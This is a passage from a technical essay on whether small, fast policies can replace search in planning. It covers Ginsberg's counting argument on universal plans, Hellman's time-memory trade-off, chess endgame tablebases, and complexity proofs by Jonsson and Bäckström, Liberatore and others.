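Stronger optimization also has a drawback. In practice $Q$ is estimated by a trained network and contains errors, and an optimizer that searches for the highest estimate tends to find actions that the network overrates. Ordinary methods limit this overestimation by training two value networks and using the lower estimate, which is equivalent to subtracting one standard deviation from their mean. That was not enough for the iterative policy, and Marino and colleagues had to subtract 2.5 standard deviations. Part of a policy's apparent gap can therefore come from errors in $Q$, and closing that part would bring no extra reward.

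The reliance on $Q$ also limits what this gap can show about planning. $Q$ summarizes all the later consequences of an action, so a network that estimates it in one pass has already amortized the work of looking ahead. In the planning problems that Bäckström and Jonsson built from 3SAT, the first action is a choice between two claims. A policy that compares their exact $Q$ values picks the right one and has no amortization gap relative to $Q$. But computing those values is as hard as solving 3SAT, and determining whether a small network can do it requires proofs about circuits.

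## Counting arguments and time–memory trade-offs

The simplest proofs about circuits use counting. If there are more policies than small circuits, some policies have no small circuit. Planning researchers argued over what follows from this in the winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*, two years after Marcel Schoppers introduced universal plans.

Schoppers wanted robots to cope with unpredictable surroundings. In one of his examples, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over or moves them. A fixed sequence of moves fails as soon as the baby interferes, but a robot with a universal plan looks at the blocks again and takes the action listed for the arrangement it sees. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg set aside the effort of working out such a plan and asked how much space it would take to write one down. He defined the plan as prescribing only primitive actions, which the agent can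 execute immediately. This excludes "stop and think", which would bring back the runtime planning that a universal plan is supposed to replace.

### Ginsberg's count

Suppose a robot has $n$ sensors that each report yes or no, that every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then $2^n$ situations. If the robot has $a$ actuators that it can switch on or off, it has $2^a$ options in each situation, so the number of universal plans is

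$$(2^a)^{2^n} = 2^{a\,2^n}.$$

Three sensors and one actuator allow 256 plans. Five sensors and one actuator already allow about 4.3 billion.

Next, count the circuits with $g$ gates. A gate with two inputs and one output can respond to its four input combinations in 16 ways, so there are 16 types of gate. The rest of the description is wiring. Each of the $2g$ gate inputs and each of the $a$ actuators takes its signal from one of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. This gives at most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits. Different plans need different circuits, so covering all of them requires

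$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a} \ge 2^{a\,2^n}, \quad\text{or}\quad 4g + (2g+a)\log_2(g+n) \ge a\,2^n.$$

Ginsberg concludes that the number of gates grows on the order of $2^n$ for $n$ sensors. Solving the inequality more exactly gives a somewhat smaller number, because each gate can be wired in many ways. With one actuator, the number is about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 20 million for 30 and 15 billion for 40. Growth is still exponential, and plans with noticeably smaller circuits are extremely rare. With 20 sensors, fewer than one plan in $2^{36{,}000}$ fits into 30,000 gates.

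Ginsberg argues that the counting argument still holds if actions can be approximate, such as moving 1.5 inches where the ideal is 1.6, because the count applies with $a = 1$ even if one lumps all actions together and asks only whether to act.

### The same count for neural networks

If $B$ bits store all of a neural network's parameters, those parameters have $2^B$ possible settings, so the network can represent at most $2^B$ policies. A yes-or-no policy over $k$ binary features is a list of $2^k$ answers, so there are $2^{2^k}$ such policies, and a network that can represent any of them needs $B \ge 2^k$. For 40 features this is $2^{40}$ bits, or about 137 gigabytes, enough for 69 billion 16-bit parameters. For 60 features it is about 144 petabytes. A table with one bit per situation uses exactly $2^k$ bits, so no architecture or training method can use less memory than a table if it must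 be able to represent every policy.

Tolerating mistakes doesn't reduce the memory requirement much. If the network may give the wrong answer in up to 10 percent of situations, one setting of its parameters can approximate about $2^{0.47 \cdot 2^k}$ different policies. The network then needs at least $0.53 \cdot 2^k$ bits, which is still 73 gigabytes for 40 features.

The count doesn't depend on running time, so little about search follows from it. A planning program that takes up $B$ bits and runs for a week on every query still computes only one function, so programs of that length also cover at most $2^B$ policies. Ginsberg noticed this problem. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so he asks whether his proof implies that planning is impossible in general. He thinks not, because people solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, and a program might do the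 same if the environment is predictable enough. But in a predictable environment, a policy that doesn't search could also be small.

### Fruitcake, penguins and caches

Chapman (1989) made this objection in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, published in the same issue. The proof concerns arbitrary functions, so the same reasoning would show that vision takes computation exponential in the number of pixels. Vision is feasible because images are far from arbitrary, and Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to be far from arbitrary too. He and Philip Agre had designed Pengi, a program that plays a video game without making plans.

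The two sides disagreed most concretely about Ginsberg's puzzle of stacking nine labeled blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than $9! = 362{,}880$ arrangements. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for the puzzle, but the plan relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block had to move first. Ginsberg found this unsurprising, since a sensor that reports "take action 1 now" makes any plan trivial.

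Chapman's answer was Blockhead, a program that he wrote in one day. It handles 45 blocks, which have $45! \approx 10^{56}$ arrangements, and its central circuit has only 152 gates. The circuit never receives a whole arrangement. It controls a few markers that a simulated visual system can move around the scene, and for each marker it learns whether the marked spot is a block, the table or empty space, and what label a block has. Blockhead solves a slightly more general problem, copying the rightmost stack of blocks:

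1. Put a marker on any block and walk it down to the table, then back up onto the lowest block. Jump to the right until there is nothing further to jump to. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to copy.
2. Find another block with the same label.
3. Walk a second marker from that block up to the top of its pile. If the top block is a different one, put it on the table and repeat this step.
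4. Move the freed block to the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block. If it points to empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The circuit can be small because most differences between arrangements of blocks don't matter. To free a block, Blockhead only has to remove whatever is on top of it, so one rule covers an enormous number of arrangements.

The count of 152 gates excludes visual processing. As Chapman admits, the visual system reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. This probably hides no exponential computation, since finding a given label among 45 blocks takes at most 45 comparisons. The markers also give Blockhead a memory, so its actions depend on more than the current sensor readings. Before each move, it shifts the markers up and down the stacks, which takes longer when the stacks are taller. Blockhead therefore computes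 at runtime, but it never compares alternative plans, and the number of steps per move stays below a small polynomial in the number of blocks. A family of networks that grow with the number of blocks could do the same work with a fixed amount of computation for each problem size.

Blockhead shows that one problem with a huge number of situations has a small policy. Chapman does not claim that all problems have one. He concedes that Pengi is blind to certain kinds of new situations and that many tasks require planning.

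*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes a universal plan as a cache, a store of ready answers for classes of situations. A cache shortens the average response time but takes up space. Schoppers considered both extremes of this trade-off undesirable, but defended using more space. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg's objection applies to the first kind. He had already granted that an agent might well prepare for all reasonably likely contingencies, as long as it can plan again when something unlikely happens, because otherwise its designers' decisions limit it permanently.

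### From most policies to useful ones

Ginsberg also had an argument that did not depend on counting. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely, so he saw no reason to expect a compact universal plan for winning by a tactical combination. But a policy can be very sensitive to its inputs and still be small. For example, 39 exclusive-or gates can compute the policy "act if an odd number of the 40 features are on", even though flipping any single feature reverses the answer.

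Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later disputed the assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur. He counted only the $w$ states the world can actually be in, and found that the size of the average plan grows in proportion to $w/\log w$. This alone helps little, because $w$ is enormous. In Blocksworld with $N$ blocks, he estimates $w$ at about $N^N$. But his actual universal plans for this domain grow only as $N^3$. For nine blocks, $N^N$ is about 387 million and $N^3$ is 729.

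The difference comes from variables. A rule such as "if some block $x$ is on top of the block you need, put $x$ on the table" applies to every block, while a circuit without variables needs a separate version for each. For plans with variables, Schoppers estimates a size of

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{w}{\log w}\right)^{1/\log_p(p+(b-1)v)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the number of preconditions of an action, $v$ the number of those that introduce a new variable, and $b$ the number of objects that each variable can stand for. Without variables, $v$ is zero and the exponent is 1. With three preconditions, one of which introduces a variable that can stand for ten objects, the exponent is about 0.44, and $10^{12}$ shrinks to roughly 200,000, ignoring constant factors.

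However, the result depends on what counts as a good answer. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that finding a plan in Blocksworld is easy but finding a shortest one is NP-hard. A small policy that reaches the goal may therefore take unnecessary steps.

A second count shows how unrepresentative the average policy is. A request of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 8,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{8000}$ such requests. Even if each one needed its own policy over 40 features, they would be a tiny fraction of the $2^{2^{40}}$ possible policies. Nearly all the policies in Ginsberg's count are therefore answers to questions that nobody could write down. If a request fully specifies the rules and the goal, the request and a general planner together are already a short program for the right policy. Counting doesn't settle whether the policy also has a small, fast circuit.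 Jonsson and Bäckström and others later addressed that question with proofs about structured planning problems.

### Storage for problems without usable structure

Some problems have a short description but no structure that anyone knows how to use. Inverting a function is the standard example. Let $f$ be a function from $N$ inputs to $N$ outputs that is easy to compute. Each query supplies an output $y$, and the solver must find an $x$ with $f(x) = y$. Exhaustive search stores nothing but tries up to $N$ inputs per query, while a complete table stores $N$ rows and needs only one lookup.

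Methods in between are simplest for a permutation, a function that sends each input to a different output. *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice* (2014) explains the case in which repeated application of $f$ visits every point in a single cycle. With $N = 100$, one stores every tenth point on the cycle, each paired with the stored point before it. To invert $y$, one applies $f$ repeatedly, starting from $y$, until a stored point turns up. One then goes back to the previous stored point and applies $f$ until the output is $y$, and the input that produced it is the answer. This takes about ten steps with ten stored pairs. For $N = 10^{12}$, it takes about a million steps with a million pairs. In general, the number $S$ of stored items and the number $T$ of steps can take any values with $S \cdot T \approx N$.

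Most functions are not permutations, so two inputs can lead to the same output, and from then on their paths are identical. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method that works despite this and applied it to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that uses a 56-bit key to turn a 64-bit block of text into another 64-bit block. The attacker has the encrypted version of a common text, such as eight blanks, and wants the key. For each key $K$, let $f(K)$ be the encryption of eight blanks under $K$ with the last 8 bits dropped. The result has 56 bits, the length of a key, so one can apply $f$ to it again.

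1. Before any query, choose $m$ random keys and apply $f$ to each of them $t$ times. This produces $m$ chains. Store only the first and last key of each chain, and discard the rest.
2. When an encrypted block arrives, drop its last 8 bits to get $y$, which equals $f(K)$ for the unknown key $K$.
3. Check whether $y$ is the end of a stored chain. If it is not, apply $f$ to it and check again, up to $t$ times.
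4. When a match turns up, go to the start of that chain and recompute it up to the key just before $y$. Test whether this key decrypts the block.

Sometimes the test fails because the path from $y$ merged with a stored chain that does not contain $K$. Hellman proves that such false alarms increase the expected work by at most about half.

Merging also limits the size of a table. The $m$ chains contain about $mt$ keys, so a new chain of $t$ steps runs into an old one with probability roughly $t \cdot mt/N$. Once $mt^2$ exceeds $N$, more chains mostly repeat keys that the table already covers. At $mt^2 = N$, about 80 percent of the keys in a table are distinct, but the table covers only about $0.8/t$ of all keys. Hellman therefore builds around $t$ tables and changes which bits of the encrypted block $f$ keeps in each one. Chains in different tables can then cross at a key without merging.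 Altogether the method stores $mt$ pairs and takes $t^2$ steps, or $N^{2/3}$ of each if $m = t = N^{1/3}$.

Hellman tested this on DES with the key cut to 10 bits, so that $N = 1024$. Each table had ten chains of ten steps and covered between 6.8 and 9.1 percent of the keys, and 20 tables together covered 81.3 percent. For the full cipher he proposed $m = 10^5$, $t = 10^6$ and a million tables.

| Method for DES | Stored in advance | Work per query |
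|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | nothing | up to $7 \times 10^{16}$ encryptions |
| Hellman's tables | $10^{11}$ pairs, about $10^{13}$ bits | about $10^{12}$ encryptions on average |
| Complete table | $7 \times 10^{16}$ rows | one lookup |

Building the tables takes as many encryptions as one exhaustive search. This would have taken 11,000 years with one of the chips then available, or about 1.1 years with 10,000 chips. Hellman estimated that once the tables were built, each key would cost about \$10 to find, compared with \$5,000 by exhaustive search. Because the time per query has a fixed limit, the finished machine is a large fixed-cost policy, and the search it replaces took place before the first query. Oechslin later halved the number of calculations per query in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*.

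The saving in Hellman's design relies on many processors sharing the same memory while working on different queries. A machine that answers one query at a time has a cost per answer proportional to its size times its running time. Using $N^{2/3}$ units of memory for $N^{2/3}$ steps gives a product of $N^{4/3}$, compared with about $N$ for a small machine that runs for $N$ steps. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988), in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs*, likewise found that the usual trade-offs between time and memory alone have no asymptotic advantage over exhaustive search, and proposed adding parallel processors.

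Precomputation also fails if the problem changes between queries. The tables for eight blanks are useless if the sender mixes a fresh random number into each message before encrypting it, because each number gives a different $f$. Hellman notes that the standards proposed at the time included this precaution. Exhaustive search still works, because it does not use $f$ until the query arrives.

### Lower bounds with preprocessing

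Andrew Yao proved that any method that uses $f$ only by evaluating it needs $S \cdot T$ to be at least about $N$, however much work goes into preparing the stored data. For permutations, the method above matches this bound, so no method of this kind can do better. For random functions, there is a large gap between the bound and Hellman's method. With $N = 10^{12}$ and $S = 10^8$, the bound would allow $T = 10^4$, but Hellman's method needs $T = 10^8$.

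Hellman's analysis also assumes that $f$ behaves like a random function. *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019) describes a method by Amos Fiat and Moni Naor that works for every function, with $S = T = N^{3/4}$. In the same example, $S$ and $T$ would each be $10^9$. *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025) mentions a more recent improvement.

*Lower Bounds on the Time/Memory Tradeoff of Function Inversion* (2021) lists a long series of papers that extended Yao's lower bound to variants of the problem without improving on $S \cdot T = N$, and *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) still gives it as the best known bound. A much better bound will probably be hard to prove. According to the 2025 paper, even one restricted to methods that choose where to evaluate $f$ without waiting for earlier results would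 settle a question about circuits that has been open for about 50 years.

Let $N = 2^n$. If a family of policies uses storage and time that are both polynomial in $n$, their product is also polynomial and falls below $2^n$ for large $n$. Even the weak bound then implies that these policies cannot invert a random function that they can use only by evaluating it. Exhaustive search can invert it with almost no storage if it has time for $2^n$ steps. Unlike Ginsberg's count, this result separates fixed-cost policies from search.

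The bound applies only to methods that treat $f$ as a black box. A function with known structure may be easy to invert. For example, if $f$ multiplies by 3, a policy can divide by 3. The bound therefore does not rule out a shortcut for DES or any other particular cipher.

### Chess endgames

Chess endgames lie between Blocksworld and a random function. An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every legal position with a given small number of pieces, kings included. Programs build it backwards from the end of the game, first marking as lost all positions in which the player to move is checkmated. Then they mark a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. They repeat this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces,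 so the smaller tables must be built first.

The table for a king and queen against a king is small. By symmetry, it only has to cover ten squares for the lone king. The other king then has at most 60 squares and the queen 62, which makes at most 37,200 arrangements. Each further piece can stand on about 60 squares and can be a queen, rook, bishop, knight or pawn of either color, so the totals grow quickly. The following figures are for the Syzygy tables, a compact format that Ronald de Man developed. The size of the full eight-piece set is an estimate, since nobody has built it.

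| Pieces | Positions | Size | Bits per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB | 0.27 |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 MB | 0.30 |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB | 0.34 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | 0.35 |
| 8 | 38 quadrillion | about 2 PB | about 0.4 |

Going from six pieces to seven in a chess endgame tablebase multiplies the number of positions by 112 and the storage size by 115. Even if the size grew only eightyfold with each piece after the eighth, a tablebase covering positions with up to ten of the 32 starting pieces would take about 13 exabytes.

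De Man and Bojun Guo completed the seven-piece set in August 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The computation took exactly five months without a supercomputer, according to phhnguyen (2018) in *7-men Syzygy attempt*, a discussion among chess programmers. Once the tables exist, looking up the next move takes about as long in a position with mate in one as in a position where the win takes hundreds of moves. *Tablebase revelations* (2026), for example, describes an eight-piece position in which the win takes 584 moves, if one ignores the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

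The last column of the table measures how much structure the outcomes have. An arbitrary list of wins, draws and losses would need $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per position, but the Syzygy files use about a third of a bit, even though they also include distance information. A reply on the Lichess forum explains that compression works because similar positions often have similar outcomes. Compression shrinks the files only by a roughly constant factor, so they still grow about as fast as the number of positions.

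Part of the saving comes from doing a little computation at runtime. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* explains that the format stores wins, draws and losses with either player to move, but stores the distance to the next capture or pawn move with only one of them to move. When the other player is to move, a program has to try each legal move and look up the resulting position. No position has more than a few hundred legal moves, so this computation also has a fixed limit.

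Tablebase builders can also save space by covering only the queries people are likely to make. In 2026, the chess site Lichess released tables for eight-piece positions where at least one white pawn has a black pawn facing it on its own file. Lichess' *Op1* gives their size as 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). They cover 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions, but an estimated half of the eight-piece endings that arise in practical games. Ginsberg accepted plans of this kind, which cover the likely contingencies and leave the rest to be planned for when they arise.

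A strong search program may gain little from the stored answers. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a user reports 50,000 fast games between two copies of the chess program Stockfish, only one of which had the six-piece tables. The copy with the tables scored 1.26 Elo points better, with a margin of error of 1.46, so the test found no clear benefit. Many games are probably decided before so few pieces remain, so Stockfish could still make mistakes in six-piece endings that this test would not reveal.

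The size of a tablebase is only an upper limit on the size of a perfect policy. Chess players win with a king and queen against a king by following a few rules, without memorizing 37,200 arrangements. Nobody has proved that perfect play with seven pieces requires terabytes, and a trained chess network might compress the same knowledge further, though no short set of rules has been found for the 584-move win.

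## Proofs that some planning problems have no small, fast policy

Researchers have had more success with planning problems that come in every size than with a single chess endgame, because they can ask how quickly the smallest adequate policy grows with problem size. Ginsberg's count implies that most policies grow exponentially, but it doesn't identify any of them. Later proofs show that small, fast policies for particular domains with short descriptions would contradict something nearly all complexity theorists believe.

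These proofs have to rule out fast policies built for a single problem size as well as fast algorithms that work for all sizes, because a network trained for size 100 might encode something about that size that no general algorithm can compute quickly. Complexity theorists model this kind of help as advice.

### Advice and the Karp–Lipton theorem

Advice is a string that an algorithm receives together with its input and that depends only on the input's length. All inputs of length 500 come with the same advice, which may differ from the advice for inputs of length 501. If the advice could depend on the whole input, it could simply contain the answer. Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, stress that the algorithm receives the advice without having to compute it, though computing it may be intractable or impossible.

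P/poly is the class of problems with polynomial-size circuit families. Equivalently, it is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length, since the advice for inputs of length $n$ can be a description of the circuit for that length. The class includes some problems that no ordinary algorithm can solve. One is to decide, given a row of $n$ ones, whether program $n$ in a numbered list of all computer programs ever halts. There is only one such input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough.

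The weights of a trained network are advice in this sense, because they are the same for every query of a given size. A proof that no polynomial-length advice works therefore holds no matter how long training takes or what method it uses.

Whether NP is contained in P/poly is an open question, but Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if it is, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The hierarchy extends NP, where each question is whether something exists, such as an assignment that satisfies a formula. Questions at the second level have two parts, for example whether there is a way to wire a machine so that it works under every combination of faults. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every". A collapse to the second level would mean that every question with more parts has an equivalent question with only two.

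The proof is short. Suppose that small circuits can decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Small circuits can then also find a satisfying assignment: set the first variable to true, ask whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable, change the variable to false if it is not, and continue with the next variable. Now take any statement of the form

$$\text{for every } x \text{ there is a } y \text{ such that } \varphi(x, y),$$

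where $\varphi$ is easy to check. If small circuits can find a suitable $y$ whenever one exists, this statement is equivalent to

$$\text{there is a small circuit } C \text{ such that for every } x,\ \varphi(x, C(x)).$$

The statement has changed from "for every, there is" to "there is, for every". Repeating this exchange shortens longer alternations to two parts. The proof needs the circuit $C$ to exist, but nobody has to know how to find it, so the theorem applies to advice of any origin. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) calls it a firm belief that the hierarchy does not collapse. That claim remains unproved, and it is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

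### A domain that contains every 3SAT formula

Jonsson and Bäckström apply the theorem to planning with a domain that depends only on a number $n$ and contains every 3SAT formula with $n$ variables. The domain has three kinds of facts:

- For each variable $u_i$, one fact records that $u_i$ has the value true and another that it has the value false. An action can make either fact true as long as neither is true yet.
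- For each possible clause of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation, one fact records that the clause is satisfied. An action can make this fact true once one of the clause's literals is true.
- The goal is for all clause facts to be true.

There are $2n$ literals and therefore at most $(2n)^3 = 8n^3$ clauses. The initial state specifies the formula. Clauses that do not occur in the formula start out satisfied, and clauses that do occur start out unsatisfied. The rules and the goal are the same for every formula, so the formula is present only in the state that the policy receives.

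With three variables, for example, there are up to 216 clauses. If the formula consists of the two clauses "$u_1$ or $u_2$ or $u_3$" and "not $u_1$ or not $u_2$ or not $u_3$", then 214 clause facts are initially true, and a plan needs only four actions: set $u_1$ to true, mark the first clause, set $u_2$ to false, and mark the second clause. But a policy that sets all three variables to true reaches a dead end, because the second clause is then unsatisfied and no action can change a variable's value once it is set.

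Every action makes one false fact true, and no action makes a true fact false. There are at most $8n^3 + 2n$ facts, so a plan can have at most that many steps, which is 222 for three variables.

Jonsson and Bäckström place only weak requirements on the policy. It must choose actions that the current state permits, report success exactly when the goal holds, and output a special failure symbol if it cannot continue. It must also be acceptance-complete, the weakest of their three kinds of completeness, meaning that it eventually reaches the goal from every state where a plan exists. It may take detours, and it need not detect in advance that a state has no plan.

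Suppose that for each $n$, a policy of polynomial size and running time meets these requirements. We can then test a formula by writing it into the initial state and running the policy. After at most $8n^3 + 2n$ actions, the policy reports success if the formula is satisfiable and failure otherwise. The test calls a polynomial-time policy polynomially many times, so it runs in polynomial time. Since the policy depends only on $n$, it is polynomial advice for 3SAT. NP would then lie in P/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

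Jonsson and Bäckström note that no compression method can avoid this result, including the variables Schoppers used to shrink his Blocksworld plans. A fast method for producing a plan from every solvable state doesn't fit into polynomial space, even though each of these states has a plan of polynomial length that is easy to check.

The theorem also applies to a search program with a polynomial time limit. A planner that stops after $n^5$ steps is a polynomial-time policy, so it too must fail on some solvable states. Search avoids the bound only if it may run much longer on hard queries.

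### Removing the size limit or the time limit

Both limits are necessary for this result. Without the size limit, a table of actions works. In their companion theorem, Jonsson and Bäckström arrange this table as a decision tree that checks one fact at each level. With 222 facts, a query takes at most 222 checks, but the tree may have $2^{222}$ (about $7 \times 10^{66}$) end points. A planner that runs again in each state works if there is no time limit, and it needs only polynomial memory because it can look for the plan one action at a time without storing all of it.

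The planner has to find *shortest* plans, or the agent using it may never reach the goal. In an example adapted from Jonsson and Bäckström, a robot has to open a door in a room with a lamp. If the lamp is on, its planner returns the plan "switch the lamp off, open the door". If the lamp is off, the planner returns "switch the lamp on, open the door". Both plans work, but a robot that replans after each action will switch the lamp on and off forever. If the planner always returns a shortest plan, each action brings the robot one step closer to the goal, so it eventually gets there.

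This construction also produces small, fast policies for any class of problems where an algorithm can find shortest plans in polynomial time. Jonsson and Bäckström leave open whether such policies always exist when finding a plan is easy but finding a shortest one is hard.

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström's *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* shows that allowing random choices does not give every planning problem a small, fast policy, but it describes a restricted class of problems that do have small, fast randomized policies that are complete in a probabilistic sense. Deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete for this class, so these policies probably need a very large number of actions for some problems, even though each action is quick to choose. If they always reached the goal in few actions, one could prove that a problem is solvable by writing down its policy and running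 it a few times, and few specialists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have such short proofs. In experiments, the randomized planner was not consistently faster or slower than a deterministic one.

### Shortest plans in Blocksworld

Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, proved an earlier theorem that uses the same assumption about NP and P/poly but concerns only shortest plans. As Jonsson and Bäckström report it, there are Blocksworld goals for which no small, fast policy always produces a shortest plan. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, had already proved that finding shortest plans is NP-hard even when the goal specifies the position of every block, but that result is evidence only against a fast general algorithm. Selman's theorem is also evidence against small, fast policies prepared for a single goal, no matter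 how much effort goes into preparing them.

The practical loss may be small, because a simple policy produces plans at most twice as long as the shortest. A block is settled if it and everything below it already stand as the goal requires. If some block can move directly to its final place, the policy moves it there. Otherwise, it takes an unsettled block from the top of a stack and puts it on the table. Any plan must move every unsettled block at least once, and this policy moves each one at most twice. Selman's theorem therefore rules out a small, fast policy that always finds the shortest plan in Blocksworld, but not one that always reaches the goal in at most twice as many moves. No such compromise is available in Jonsson and Bäckström's domain, because a policy that chooses the wrong values there never reaches the goal.

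### Compilability and uncertain outcomes

Policies matter even more when actions have uncertain outcomes, because an agent cannot rely on a fixed list of actions. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem by giving the rewards and the probability of each next state for every state and action. An explicit MDP lists all states, while a succinct MDP describes them with true-or-false variables and uses circuits to compute probabilities and rewards, so a short description can cover exponentially many states.

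Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, asks whether every succinct MDP has an optimal policy that is also a small circuit. Showing that the policy is hard to find does not settle this, because something hard to find can still be small. The halting problem is undecidable, for example, yet the answer for any given program is a single bit. Liberatore therefore uses the theory of compilability, which describes how hard a problem remains after preprocessing.

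This theory divides a query into a fixed part $x$, which is available in advance, and a varying part $y$, which arrives later. A problem $S$ is compilable to P if there is a function $f$ with outputs of polynomial length and a polynomial-time problem $S'$ such that

$$(x, y) \in S \iff (f(x, |y|), y) \in S'.$$

The function $f$ does the preparation and may take any amount of computation. Chen (2018), in *Parameter Compilation*, gives the example of answering many queries about whether two nodes in a network are connected. Labeling every node once with its connected region reduces each query to a comparison of two labels. Chen adds that allowing preparation that no computer could carry out makes negative results stronger, but is less useful for positive ones, because someone has to be able to use the prepared data. In planning, the fixed part is the domain and the varying part is the current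 state.

Liberatore constructs an MDP for each $n$ that works like a game:

1. Random draws produce a 3SAT formula with $n$ variables and $(2n)^3$ clauses.
2. The policy declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable.
3. Further random draws produce an assignment to the variables.
4. The declaration "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. The declaration "satisfiable" earns $2^{n+1}$ if the assignment satisfies the formula, and 1 otherwise.

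If the formula is unsatisfiable, declaring it satisfiable earns only 1. If $k \ge 1$ of the $2^n$ assignments satisfy it, this declaration earns on average

$$\Big(1 - \frac{k}{2^n}\Big) \cdot 1 + \frac{k}{2^n} \cdot 2^{n+1} = 1 - \frac{k}{2^n} + 2k,$$

which is more than 2. For $n = 3$ and a single satisfying assignment, the average is 2.875. An optimal policy must therefore decide the satisfiability of every formula it might see. The MDP depends only on $n$, so a small optimal policy would again be polynomial advice for 3SAT. This remains true if the policy may also look at past states.

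An agent can work out a whole policy beforehand, or it can observe the current state and work out only the next action. Liberatore shows that no method of storing a whole policy can always fit an optimal one in polynomial space, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Working out one action at a time requires no stored policy, but the agent then faces an NP-hard problem each time it must choose an optimal action.

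However, the proof requires exact optimality, and the game is easy to play almost perfectly. For $n = 3$, the random formula has 216 clauses. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability $7/8$ and all 216 clauses with probability $(7/8)^{216}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. There are eight assignments, so fewer than one formula in 400 billion is satisfiable. A policy that always declares "unsatisfiable" loses less than a hundred-billionth of a unit of expected reward.

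### Policies that only need to be roughly right

In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002), Allender, Arora and colleagues remove this weakness by constructing problems where even poor approximations require large policies. They contrast these problems with coloring a map in three colors. Finding a coloring may be hard, but any coloring can be written compactly as a list of colors. If PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, their MDPs have no compact good policy. This assumption is weaker, and so safer, than the one about NP, because PSPACE contains NP.

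The construction uses Arthur–Merlin games. Merlin has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur of a claim, such as that a planning problem has a solution. Arthur can only do polynomial-time computations, but he can flip coins and send the results to Merlin as challenges. If the claim is true, Merlin has a strategy that always convinces Arthur. If it is false, every strategy fails with overwhelming probability, because Merlin cannot foresee the challenges. With polynomially many rounds, such games exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE.

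Allender and colleagues turn the game into an MDP. The state is the content of Arthur's memory, and the actions are the bits that Merlin sends. Arthur's coin flips make the transitions random, and the only reward comes when Arthur accepts. Each bit of Arthur's memory depends on just a few bits from the step before, so the MDP has a short description. A policy for this MDP is a strategy for Merlin, and its expected reward is proportional to the probability that Arthur accepts.

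Suppose that a small circuit earns at least 1 percent of the optimal reward. We can then check a claim by having the circuit play Merlin in 1,000 games and accepting the claim if Arthur accepts at least once. If the claim is true, Merlin wins each game with probability at least $0.01$, so he loses all 1,000 with probability at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000. If the claim is false and Merlin's chance of winning each game is one in a billion, he wins at least one with probability at most one in a million. Arthur's part is also fast to compute, so the whole procedure is a small circuit with random bits, which a standard argument replaces with fixed ones. Every PSPACE problem would then be in P/poly.

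The same reasoning works if the circuit earns only $1/n^{10}$ of the optimum, or any other inverse-polynomial fraction, because more repetitions compensate for a worse policy. Under a stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues even rule out policies within an exponential factor of the optimum. These bounds depend on the all-or-nothing reward. In a problem that rewards partial progress, such as Blocksworld with a penalty for each move, a simple policy can come much closer to the optimum.

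*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) extends a theorem by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only incomplete observations of the state. The paper shows that some POMDPs have no approximately optimal policy of even quasi-polynomial size, such as $n^{\log_2 n}$, unless the exponential hierarchy (the exponential-time counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy) collapses. For $n = 1024$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is already $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

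### How many queries a small policy gets wrong

A worst-case theorem implies only that the policy fails on some queries. Jonsson and Bäckström's result would still hold if a small policy failed on a single formula for each $n$. A trained network's failure rate on the queries it actually receives matters more.

Allender and colleagues address this with a known result about PSPACE. If PSPACE is not in P/poly, they can choose the underlying problem so that every small policy performs very badly on a non-negligible share of the states. The result relies on problems whose answers on particular inputs one can recover from answers on random inputs. A linear function $g$, calculated with remainders modulo a prime number, shows how this works. For any shift $r$,

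$$g(x) = 2g(x + r) - g(x + 2r).$$

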